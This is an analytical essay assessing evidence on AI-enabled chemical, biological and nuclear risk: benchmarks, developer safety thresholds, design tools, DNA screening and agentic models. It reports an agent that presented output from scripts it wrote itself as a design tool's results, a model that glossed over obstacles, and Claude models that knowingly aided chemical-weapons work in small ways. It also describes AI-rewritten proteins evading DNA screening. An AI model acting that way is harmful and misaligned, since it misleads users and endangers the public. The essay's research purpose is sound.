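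Outscoring 94 percent of virologists on the test does not show that o3 was a better virologist than they were. The answer key records what a few experts agreed on after review, and individual experts often disagree with that consensus. SecureBio's explanation is that models have learned from the opinions of many specialists and so are unusually good at predicting what the group would say. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. Now that models can outscore experts, it is no longer obvious in such cases whether the models or the key are right.

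A score also doesn't show that a novice would succeed. A benchmark measures how the model alone answers a well-posed question written by an expert. A novice has to notice the problem, describe it, recognize a good answer and then carry it out. SecureBio anticipated the first part of this objection and replied that tutorials, and the models themselves, can bring a beginner to the point where expert questions arise. That is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 27.7 percent on this test with access to models, while o3 by itself had scored 43.8 percent.

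The virologists' habits suggest a similar gap between what models can do and how much people use them. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using such a model.

### Saturation, refusals and distance from the real task

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Models can still improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, but new ones already exceed the threshold at which Anthropic treats a score as notable, the expert average of 22.1 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed it by October 2024, and each of the newer Claude models in the table scored more than double the threshold. It therefore can't help anyone decide which new models need stronger protection.

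Refusals distort the scores in the other direction. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of SecureBio's questions about especially dangerous human pathogens. If a model answers a tenth of the questions and gets 70 percent of those right, its score is 7 percent when refusals count as failures and 70 percent when the tester ignores them. Neither figure measures the model's knowledge, because the questions it answered may have been the easier ones. Developers try to avoid this problem by testing "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety training. Even these versions sometimes refuse, as Anthropic noticed with Mythos 5.1 on a small fraction of tasks.

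Web access can also inflate test scores, because a model that finds the answer to a question online gets credit for reasoning it did not do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a lower score for o3 on one laboratory test than the company had published before, because OpenAI had since removed more of these cases. But an attacker would also have web access, so a score that partly reflects good searching may be more realistic.

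The more serious criticism is that tests that more closely resemble a real attack are also harder to grade. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test related to DNA order screening because its grading can pass designs that would not work in a living cell and fail some that might. The company is "increasingly concerned" that the results are poor proxies for biological viability. SecureBio has built longer tasks, done entirely on a computer, in which models use software to complete several steps of a design. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on these tasks, but it refused some of them so often that SecureBio could conclude little.

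### What Anthropic decided about Claude Opus 4

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or to withholding a model. According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, most companies have converged on roughly the same threshold for biology, "non-expert uplift", which a model reaches when it would give people without specialist training the help they need to cause serious biological harm. The brief also considers thresholds based on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, which would measure risk directly, but the estimates are too uncertain to apply reliably.

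Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which aim to stop people from stealing the model or using it to develop CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents this as its first release under that standard. In the accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections. Its policy requires them if a model reaches the threshold or if Anthropic has not established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic later explained that, because scores had risen, it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training.

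Anthropic had ruled this out for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could no longer do so for Opus 4. The decision therefore does not prove that Opus 4 could help novices build weapons, although Anthropic's small planning trials did provide some evidence that it could. The company added that it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

### OpenAI's and Google's decisions

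In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system had reached that level.

ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. It beat the average expert on virology troubleshooting, but so did every model OpenAI compared it with, including the much older GPT-4o. All the models outscored about four in five of the PhD-level experts on questions about tacit knowledge but fell short of the experts' consensus answers. ChatGPT agent was better than earlier models at fixing faulty laboratory procedures but worse than the median of 19 scientists. Outside specialists found no significant uplift in designing new biological threats.

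Seven experts who each spent several hours with a helpful-only version thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields. They thought beginners would still need practical skill and judgment, and that the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice. The system made mistakes that could waste months of work for even a semi-experienced person. In one of SecureBio's tests, it failed to run a design tool, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as the tool's results.

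No single result crossed a threshold, and OpenAI did not claim that one had. It argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the High level, and that a series of small improvements can carry a model over it even if each looks minor. This concern is reasonable, because a company that compares each model only with the previous one and ignores gains below five points could miss a forty-point gain over ten releases.

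Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and the company also sets earlier alert thresholds. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift, meaning significant help to attackers with few resources. Google took precautions while it was still evaluating the model. All three companies acted before they knew whether their models posed this risk, but only Google has a separate alert threshold for this purpose.

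### The 2026 system cards

Since then, it has become routine for developers to treat new models as having reached the threshold for helping novices. OpenAI classed both models in its *GPT-5.6 August update* as High in biology and chemistry, including the one that free users get by default. Anthropic now calls its version of the threshold CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and has treated successive models as having reached it. In September 2026 it wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold, a question it had also left open for Opus 4 more than a year earlier.

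Anthropic also has less reason to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold once the protections are in place, and it writes that it may then spend less time discussing the question. This is an efficient use of a safety team, but it means that the organization with the best access to the models is no longer trying very hard to find out whether they help novices, and NIST's conclusion depends on the answer.

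Attention has moved to a second threshold, CB-2, which a model reaches if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In July Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds.

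For Mythos 5.1, the evidence came mostly from people working with the model. Biologists rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. The model was strong on planning and summarizing the literature but weak on new ideas, and it reassured users about obstacles until somebody challenged it. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. This is a reason to expect less uplift for novices than the benchmark scores suggest.

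Anthropic also commissioned an exercise as a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Five teams had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease with a model's help. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, and RAND's exercise had shown that users judge poorly how much a model helped them. Five teams are also too few to show that a model erases the advantage of expertise.

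Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2 but restricted access to dual-use biology anyway, as it had for Mythos 5. It has kept that approach for its newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. The version open to everyone has biology safeguards, and biomedical researchers can seek access to the other through a vetting program.

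The focus on experts has some support from outside the laboratory. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". This is Anthropic's own account, and "could support" covers a lot of legitimate research. Still, the people it describes were scientists, whereas the 2025 thresholds were mainly about novices.

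### Governments and open-weight models

Government bodies have also tested models, but have published less about biology than the companies have. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology and other areas before its release in 2024. By 2025 the British body, now the UK AI Security Institute, reported that leading models approached or exceeded expert performance on tests of biological knowledge. This finding agrees with SecureBio's results and has the same limits. NIST has not used any of this testing to revise section 2.1.

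The International AI Safety Report 2026, the successor to the interim report that the Johns Hopkins Center recommended to NIST, describes the situation much as the developers do. It notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop weapons. This records what the companies decided, so it should not count as additional evidence of danger. The report also says that it remains hard to judge how far material barriers still hold attackers back, which is close to what NIST wrote about key barriers a year and a half earlier.

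Benchmark scores matter more for open-weight models, because anyone can remove the safeguards, which leaves the scores as nearly the whole case for or against release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as good as possible at hazardous biology, with web access. The copy still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had not classed as High, and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. This is a better test than questioning the model as released, and it addresses the Johns Hopkins Center's complaint that nobody had measured a model after deliberate training on relevant data. The result is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI had just described its models of that period as on the cusp of High. In April 2026, SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models, and none matched its virology score.

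### Two rules of proof

NIST was reassured in 2024 because research had not shown a substantial increase in the likelihood of an attack. Since 2025, developers have strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out such an increase. The same facts can support both positions.

Suppose a study estimates uplift with a 95% confidence interval, and someone has decided on the largest uplift they would tolerate. The two rules are then

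NIST's rule: report an increase only if the bottom of the interval is above "no effect"

developers' rule: add safeguards unless the top of the interval is below the tolerable limit

Active Site's interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without models. Because it starts below 1, the result is reassuring under NIST's rule. The developers' rule calls for safeguards if the limit is a doubling, since the interval extends above 2, but not if the limit is a tripling. Neither NIST nor the developers have published a numerical limit, and their thresholds instead use words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully".

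The two rules also treat weak studies in opposite ways. With a quarter of the participants, the same trial would have produced an interval of very roughly 0.07 to 8.7. That result would have been just as reassuring under NIST's rule, but it would have made the case for safeguards much stronger under the developers' rule. A company that wants to avoid safeguards therefore benefits from small studies under NIST's rule but needs large ones under the developers'. This seems to me the best argument for the developers' rule, and it applies to the two small studies NIST relied on.

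The stakes provide another argument. Safeguards are worth their cost if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the model really does give dangerous uplift, L is the harm that the safeguards would then be expected to prevent, and C is what they cost. If L is a thousand times C, the safeguards are worth having at any probability above 0.1 percent. Waiting for statistical significance means demanding far more certainty than that. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* makes the case less formally. The company concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would develop a weapon, and says that the stakes justify acting early. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, praised OpenAI for classing ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Anthropic had a practical reason as well, since acting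 early gave it time to test and refine the protections before it needed them.

The case for NIST's rule starts from the fact that almost nothing can be ruled out as a help to attackers. No study has ruled out search engines or university courses, yet few people would restrict them on that ground. Precautions also burden people, largely legitimate researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. If most of the earlier blocks were mistakes, the burden of precaution (C) was higher than necessary. The harm prevented (L) is also smaller if the safeguards work poorly, so a large possible harm does not justify every precaution.

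NIST's task also differed from the developers'. It was summarizing research for organizations of every kind, while they were deciding whether to release a particular product. The two tasks can follow different rules, but a summary should say what studies found, and NIST went from reporting that an effect had not been shown to suggesting that models "do not substantially increase" the likelihood of an attack. Giving the range of effects that the studies could not exclude would have served both purposes.

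### Developers as their own judges

The strictness of the developers' rule depends on the people who apply it. Each company sets its own threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results. It has an interest in releasing the model, and perhaps a smaller one in making it sound powerful. In May 2025, a critic noted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the companies' plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced systems.

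Outsiders can check some of these claims. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before release with the biological content filters switched off and published its own scores, but it had the model for only eight days, on OpenAI's terms. Other claims are nearly impossible to verify. A reviewer of OpenAI's safeguards wrote in *ChatGPT Agent* that a claim to have met the company's security standard is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

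The problem is worst for CB-2, where the evidence consists largely of expert opinion that Anthropic collected and interpreted. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, highlights this dependence on human-run evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an update to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Two months earlier, the company had described its judgment on that threshold as much less clear than before. The update did not necessarily loosen the threshold, but outsiders must place a good deal of trust in a company that can both revise the threshold and decide whether its model has crossed it.

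## Biological and chemical design tools

Most of the evidence so far concerns language models, but Section 2.1 also has a paragraph on design tools. It appears to be based on Sandbrink, who considers how the wider access that language models may bring could combine with the greater harm that design tools may allow. With neither kind of AI, only a few groups could cause large-scale harm. Language models alone would let more people do what those groups can already do, while design tools alone would let the same few groups cause worse harm. With both, many people could cause that worse harm.

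A small calculation shows why the last cell is the worrying one:

expected harm = number of capable people × chance that each attacks and succeeds × harm per attack

Suppose language models multiply the number of capable people by ten, and design tools multiply the harm per attack by ten. Expected harm rises a hundredfold if everyone can use the design tools, but nineteenfold if only the original experts can, because the experts cause ten times the original harm and the newcomers add nine times. The increase therefore depends heavily on whether language models help newcomers use design tools.

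Sandbrink gives three reasons for expecting design tools to increase the worst possible harm. First, some biologists think there is a trade-off in natural pathogens between spreading easily and causing severe disease, which deliberate design might overcome. Sandbrink considers terrorism with such a pathogen unlikely, because few people have the motive and the work would still take skill, time and resources. Second, governments might become more interested in biological weapons. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. More predictable weapons would weaken the case against using them. Third, design tools could undermine controls that recognize dangerous agents by their resemblance to known ones.

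All of this was a forecast, since the design tools of 2023 could produce only proteins with relatively simple, single functions.

### What laboratories have made

The earliest demonstration was in chemistry, when Urbina and colleagues used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules. Their 2022 paper is in NIST's reference list. Within hours the model produced tens of thousands of candidates, some known and some new, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Drug developers need to predict toxicity to avoid it, but the same ability can be used to design toxic molecules.

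But the output was only a list of candidate molecules. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and a chemist would still need a way to make the molecule. The list also does not show uplift, because that would require knowing how many equally toxic molecules a chemist could have found in published work.

Biologists have gone further and made some of what their tools designed. The same review describes these laboratory results:

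| What AI designed | Result in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Enzymes | About as efficient as natural ones, with as little as 31% of the sequence in common |
| A fluorescent protein | Worked, with 58% of its sequence in common with the closest known one |
| Proteins that bind to a chosen target | Bound 3 to 300 times more strongly than earlier designs, across seven targets |
| Complete genomes of bacteriophages | 16 viable viruses |

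In 2025, researchers used fine-tuned versions of Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA, to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. This was a large advance over the single-function proteins of two years earlier, but it is still far from designing a human pathogen. The researchers started from a small existing phage, and later work found that Evo 2's viable phage genomes stay close to known sequences. Other studies found that Evo 2 reproduces the large-scale organization of genomes poorly.

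To cause a catastrophe, a pathogen would need several properties at once, such as the ability to spread between people and survive their immune response. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory. This is somewhat reassuring, but anyone who succeeded would have good reasons not to publish.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, similarly concludes that biological models have limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Someone trying to design a worse pathogen would need that ability or a great deal of laboratory testing. Sandbrink's claim about the ceiling of harm is therefore still a forecast, although the phages make it less remote than it was in 2023.

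### Screening DNA orders

Turning a biological design into a physical agent requires the DNA. Companies that sell synthetic DNA compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins and review any close matches. They also check the customer's identity and whether the stated purpose is plausible, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains. Sandbrink wanted governments to make screening mandatory. The UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have since put forward guidance or legislation on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026).

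Screening software mainly checks for resemblance to known dangers, and Sandbrink predicted that people would use design tools to exploit this. A Microsoft-led team tested the prediction in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in *Science*, by using AI to rewrite proteins of concern. Thousands of the rewritten versions got past the software. A group from several organizations then developed and deployed updates that substantially improved detection.

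The whole study took place on a computer. The team judged which versions would probably still work from their predicted shape, and did not test any in a laboratory. The danger depends on two probabilities:

chance of a working, undetected design = chance that it gets past screening × chance that it works, given that it got past

The study measured the first. NIST and Microsoft scientists examined the second in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025). They used harmless proteins as stand-ins, as the Johns Hopkins Center had recommended to NIST the year before. Redesigned proteins often had the right predicted shape but did not necessarily keep their activity. The team concluded that current tools can't reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both works and escapes detection. Checking the designs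 also took considerable time, skill and money.

The enzymes and the fluorescent protein worked despite large differences from natural ones. Ikonomova and colleagues probably got a different result because they asked how dependably a tool preserves one particular protein's function, whereas a researcher who wants a new enzyme can make many designs and report the ones that work. Their result is reassuring about attackers who can't test many designs, but less so about a government laboratory that can.

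Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested the repaired software on short stretches of the rewritten sequences, which are harder to recognize than whole genes. They scored four screening tools with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

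TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the software labels correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences it misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. A tool that screens 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences scores 0.8 if it gets 90 of each right and 0.5 if it gets 75 of each right.

The four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on stretches of 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. A 2024 US framework calls for detection at 200 nucleotides and recommends reaching 50 by October 2026. Two of the tools performed well at 50 without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions did better.

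Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the repaired software is effective against widely used design tools. But the test somewhat favored the software, because it included only rewritten sequences that at least three of the four screening tools had caught at full length. Several of the study's authors also work for organizations that make screening software or sell DNA. Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that these methods will fail if design tools become able to make working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones.

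The proposed remedy is to screen sequences by what they do. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) suggests starting with toxins, the most tractable case, and then moving on to more complicated functions. According to Wittmann and colleagues, nobody has a version of this screening ready for everyday use.

### How many tools there are

Researchers from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set out to count the tools and rate their dangers in the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They found 1,107 tools across 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

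The total is a poor measure of danger because many of these tools do nothing an attacker would want, so the researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced ones in detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats their finding that 23 percent had high misuse potential and that 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. That is about 13 tools, 8 of them fully open source. Eight may still be too many, but governments or funders could realistically approach eight groups of developers rather than a thousand.

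The researchers also found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's capabilities were and how easy it was to obtain, so developers did not seem to be holding back the riskier tools. With only 57 tools, however, a correlation weaker than about 0.26 would not have been statistically significant, so some developers may have been more careful than the result suggests.

A separate survey in the same safety report found that only 3 percent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. This figure overstates the problem because harmless tools don't need safeguards. The share of dangerous tools that have safeguards would be more useful. A chatbot can refuse a request, but most design tools can't, because a model that takes in a protein sequence and returns another has no information about the user's purpose.

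RAND is continuing the work through its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Such a list needs regular updating if the number of tools keeps growing as fast as it did in 2023 and 2024.

### Language models that operate design tools

Many design tools have no simple interface. Users must install code, format data, choose settings and work out why something failed. These difficulties keep novices away, and Sandbrink expected language models to reduce them. By 2026 language models could work as agents, running software themselves instead of only telling a person how to do it.

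For *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND team tested seven models on two parts of using biological tools, the first of which was choosing the right one. Many models scored around 80 percent on plain questions about what tools do, but mostly between 30 and 70 percent when the question described a biological goal. The two sets contained different questions, so part of the drop may be because the second set was harder. Nobody answered the questions without an agent, so the second set doesn't measure the "marginal uplift" an agent might provide, although Lee and colleagues write that it does.

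In the second part, the agents had to operate two tools, one that predicts the effects of viral mutations and one that designs proteins. They generally navigated the code and ran sensible steps, but most could not do so every time. Their failures often came from mundane mistakes, such as using an incomplete data file. This is still clear progress over earlier OpenAI models, which succeeded at most 10 percent of the time on a task with a tool that predicts protein structure.

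Giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably help. On one viral protein they did worse, possibly because the extra detail led them to focus on the wrong data. A user's expertise may therefore be less of an advantage than expected. But each agent worked from a single set of instructions, and a person who could correct mistakes along the way would probably get further.

SecureBio's benchmark covers more of the design process. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, asked 15 models to redesign a viral protein on a computer. They divided the work into a planning task and eight further steps, ran each model ten times on every task, and gave it the correct results of earlier steps where it needed them. Eleven experts did three of the tasks without AI assistants. Seven models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused everything. The two best of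 the rest were Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro:

| Task (scores from 0 to 1) | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the whole process | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Develop a design strategy | not tested | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Generate designs with the tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choose the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The models' lead in planning is partly due to the format. More complete answers scored higher, the experts had one hour, and language models easily write long, thorough lists. Their lead in choosing designs is more impressive. The models were weakest on strategy, where none scored above 0.30. Scores on that task may underrate good ideas, however, because the answer key consisted of results already in the scientific literature.

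Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating success on the whole process by multiplying the success rates for each step. For Gemini 3 Pro, four of the rates were 1, which leaves

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

or about one attempt in 37. These rates come from only ten runs each, so the result is rough. Repeated attempts would raise the chance of at least one success, but a novice would need some way to tell which attempt had succeeded. Even a perfect score means only that other software predicted a good design, since nobody made the proteins.

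Open-weight models did worse overall, partly because two of them, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, often stopped before using any tools, which a user could easily fix. When Cai and colleagues excluded those runs, the two models scored 0.96 and 0.97 at generating designs, higher than the experts. However, few runs remained, and neither model ever succeeded at strategy. In RAND's tests, open-weight models also did about as well as the others at redesigning a harmless protein. Closed models' refusals therefore protect less than they seem to, at least for the simpler steps.

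Cai and colleagues conclude that language models can "substantially lower barriers to protein design". They may well be right, but neither they nor RAND tested novices. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored lower than the models they were using, because a person had to turn the model's knowledge into an answer. Agents give novices an advantage that chatbots did not, because an agent that runs the design tool itself depends much less on the user until the work moves to a laboratory.

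In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an agent running OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts that directed a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences in three experiments. Anthropic's Claude has designed new binding proteins on its own, and researchers confirmed them in the laboratory. The protein work is the strongest evidence that language models and design tools work well together, although it comes from legitimate research and concerns single proteins.

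The same combination is useful for medicine, which makes it hard to restrict. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a biological model that generated a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which pointed to a possible route to treatment.

### Are design tools within the Profile's scope?

The Profile's first footnote uses the October 2023 executive order's definition of generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce new content. A tool that learns from natural proteins and generates new ones fits this definition well. But NIST adds that in the Profile the term "generally refers to generative foundation models". Foundation models learn from broad data and suit many uses, while section 2.1 describes design tools as "highly specialized".

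| Kind of tool | Generates new content? | Foundation model? |
|---|---|---|
| Model of whole genomes, such as Evo 2 | Yes | Arguably |
| Specialized generator of proteins or drug molecules | Yes | Usually not |
| Predictor of protein shapes or the effects of mutations | No | Usually not |

Evo 2 can reasonably be called a foundation model, since it was trained on about nine trillion units of DNA from all domains of life. The case is weaker for the drug-discovery model that Urbina and colleagues used. Tools that only make predictions fall outside both parts of the footnote, even though some could help an attacker choose among designs.

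In June 2024, the software industry group SIIA asked NIST to clarify the profile's scope (SIIA, 2024). It noted that the draft generally used "generative AI" to mean "dual-use foundation models", which under the executive order have at least tens of billions of parameters. NIST changed this to "generative foundation models" in the final version. The new wording covers smaller models, including more design tools, but keeps the vague word "generally".

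NIST probably meant the Profile to cover design tools, because it wrote a paragraph about them. SecureBio had asked it to discuss the biosecurity risks of both foundation models and design tools. A language model connected to a design tool is in scope on any reading, since NIST recommends monitoring which tools generative AI systems can access. But a university laboratory about to release a standalone design tool could reasonably conclude that the Profile was not written for it. NIST's other guide, AI 800-1, excludes models that are not general-purpose, so the laboratory would not find a clear answer there either.

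Even a laboratory that applied the Profile would learn little from section 2.1 about how to judge its tool. NIST says it will be important to assess these tools' potential for harm, but gives no measure or threshold for doing so. The executive order that commissioned the Profile did set a threshold of computing power, which was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models, as Peppin and colleagues (2025) note. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, but developers can check it.

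NIST's main finding, that language models add little to a search engine, can't fill the gap. OpenAI and RAND did not test design tools, and a search engine is the wrong baseline for them. An expert without a design tool would use older software and laboratory experiments, so the uplift is

uplift = S(expert + design tool) − S(expert + older methods)

Nobody has published a controlled study of this kind for a weapons-related task. Such a study would be harder to run safely than a trial with novices, because a successful result might be a new hazard.

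For reasons like these, Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools will probably need their own policy response. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, in its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document*, similarly asked NIST to work with scientists to describe the risks specific to design tools.

NIST could now build on existing methods for assessing these tools. The *Global Risk Index* rates tools by capability, misuse potential, accessibility and maturity, and *BioTIER* (2026) describes a second RAND method that combines an attacker's resources with the biological changes a tool might help make. Both rely on expert judgment. The laboratory framework that NIST scientists helped develop is slower and more expensive, but it measures whether a design works. Its developers offer it as a general benchmark for protein design tools.

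## Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks from language models

Section 2.1 contains very little about chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. Its only finding about language models concerns biology. It mentions chemical risks only alongside biological ones, and radiological and nuclear weapons only as part of the abbreviation "CBRN". NIST's remarks on expertise and key barriers mention only chemical and biological agents, although the physical barriers to nuclear weapons are probably the highest of all.

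In July 2024, there was limited evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks from language models. OpenAI's red team had tested GPT-4 on all three as well as biological risks, and Meta published a planning trial that month that included chemical attacks.

### The homeland security report

Executive Order 14110 also required a report on AI models that might pose CBRN risks. The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, and the department released it in June, according to MeriTalk. NIST does not link to the report in section 2.1 of the Profile, although the Profile came out a month after the report's release.

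Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) reported the department's warning that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by helping attackers plan and carry out CBRN attacks. Like NIST's opening sentence, the warning is a tentative forecast. It carries some weight as informed opinion because experts from government, AI companies, universities and outside testing groups contributed, but it does not measure uplift.

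The DHS report focuses on chemical and biological agents. CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) and FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* both describe this focus, although the CDO Magazine headline also mentions nuclear threats. When GZERO Media asked Mary Ellen Callahan, the head of the office, about the main threats from all four kinds of weapon, she said AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors" and then discussed chemistry and biology.

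### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, held a conference on AI in Rabat in October 2024 and set up an expert working group in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), concludes that tools for planning chemical synthesis and predicting toxicity could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals. Its main example of misuse is the 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues, which used a drug-discovery model rather than a chatbot. The rest of its discussion of misuse relies largely on reviews and policy papers, which do not show how much a language model would help an attacker.

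The working group pays particular attention to automated laboratories. Some let customers order experiments remotely, and others use AI to choose the next experiment. If such services spread, someone who wants a chemical may need less hands-on skill and may never handle the materials. Inspectors who watch purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity. The OPCW suggests that providers verify users' identities, screen requests and keep records. It adds that these laboratories are still most common in advanced research, so the concern is mainly about the future.

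The group also considers unintentional misuse, such as someone with too little expertise relying on a model's answer. NIST treats CBRN risk only as deliberate misuse, so an accident with a toxic chemical fits the Profile poorly, even if a chatbot's bad advice caused it.

Developers test chemistry less than biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, puts chemical and biological weapons in one category. In a footnote, OpenAI says it will prioritize biological tests and use them as indicators for the whole category because biological threats could be more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that biology scores predict ability in chemistry, so the tests could miss a model that improved only in chemistry.

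Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise gives a single conclusion on chemical and biological risk. The tests that people ran cover both, while the automated tests cover only biological risk. The card also reports that the model leads on most of Anthropic's life-science benchmarks, including one in organic chemistry. That is a reason to test it separately on chemical weapons, although the chemical results of Amazon's trial showed that skill in ordinary chemistry is not uplift.

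Anthropic has also found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when operating a computer in certain tests, sometimes knowingly supported work toward chemical weapons "in small ways", according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This shows a failure of safeguards, but not whether the help would have made any difference.

### Why the barriers differ

A nuclear weapon requires specialized equipment and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), and governments control both. This makes c, the chance of obtaining the materials, very small in the earlier formula P = a × b × c. If c is one in a million, P can't exceed one in a million, however good the advice is.

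Lack of information is also a barrier, perhaps a larger one than in biology. OpenAI notes that basic facts about nuclear weapon design are public but that much of what a builder would need is classified. A model that worked out some of the missing parts could therefore help a builder much more than a search engine could. Outsiders can't easily test for this, because a company without access to the classified information can't tell whether an answer is right, and a government that published its scoring key would reveal that information.

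The main nuclear danger may also come from different people. Anyone who already has fissile material and the facilities to use it is probably working for a state, so a trial with novices would provide little evidence about that danger. OpenAI's description of the nuclear risk includes speeding up a weapon's development "while remaining undetected", which sounds more like a government program than a lone attacker.

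Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They need neither a working bomb design nor fissile material, so the strongest reasons for doubting that AI will help someone build a nuclear weapon do not apply to them. They would usually do far less harm than nuclear weapons.

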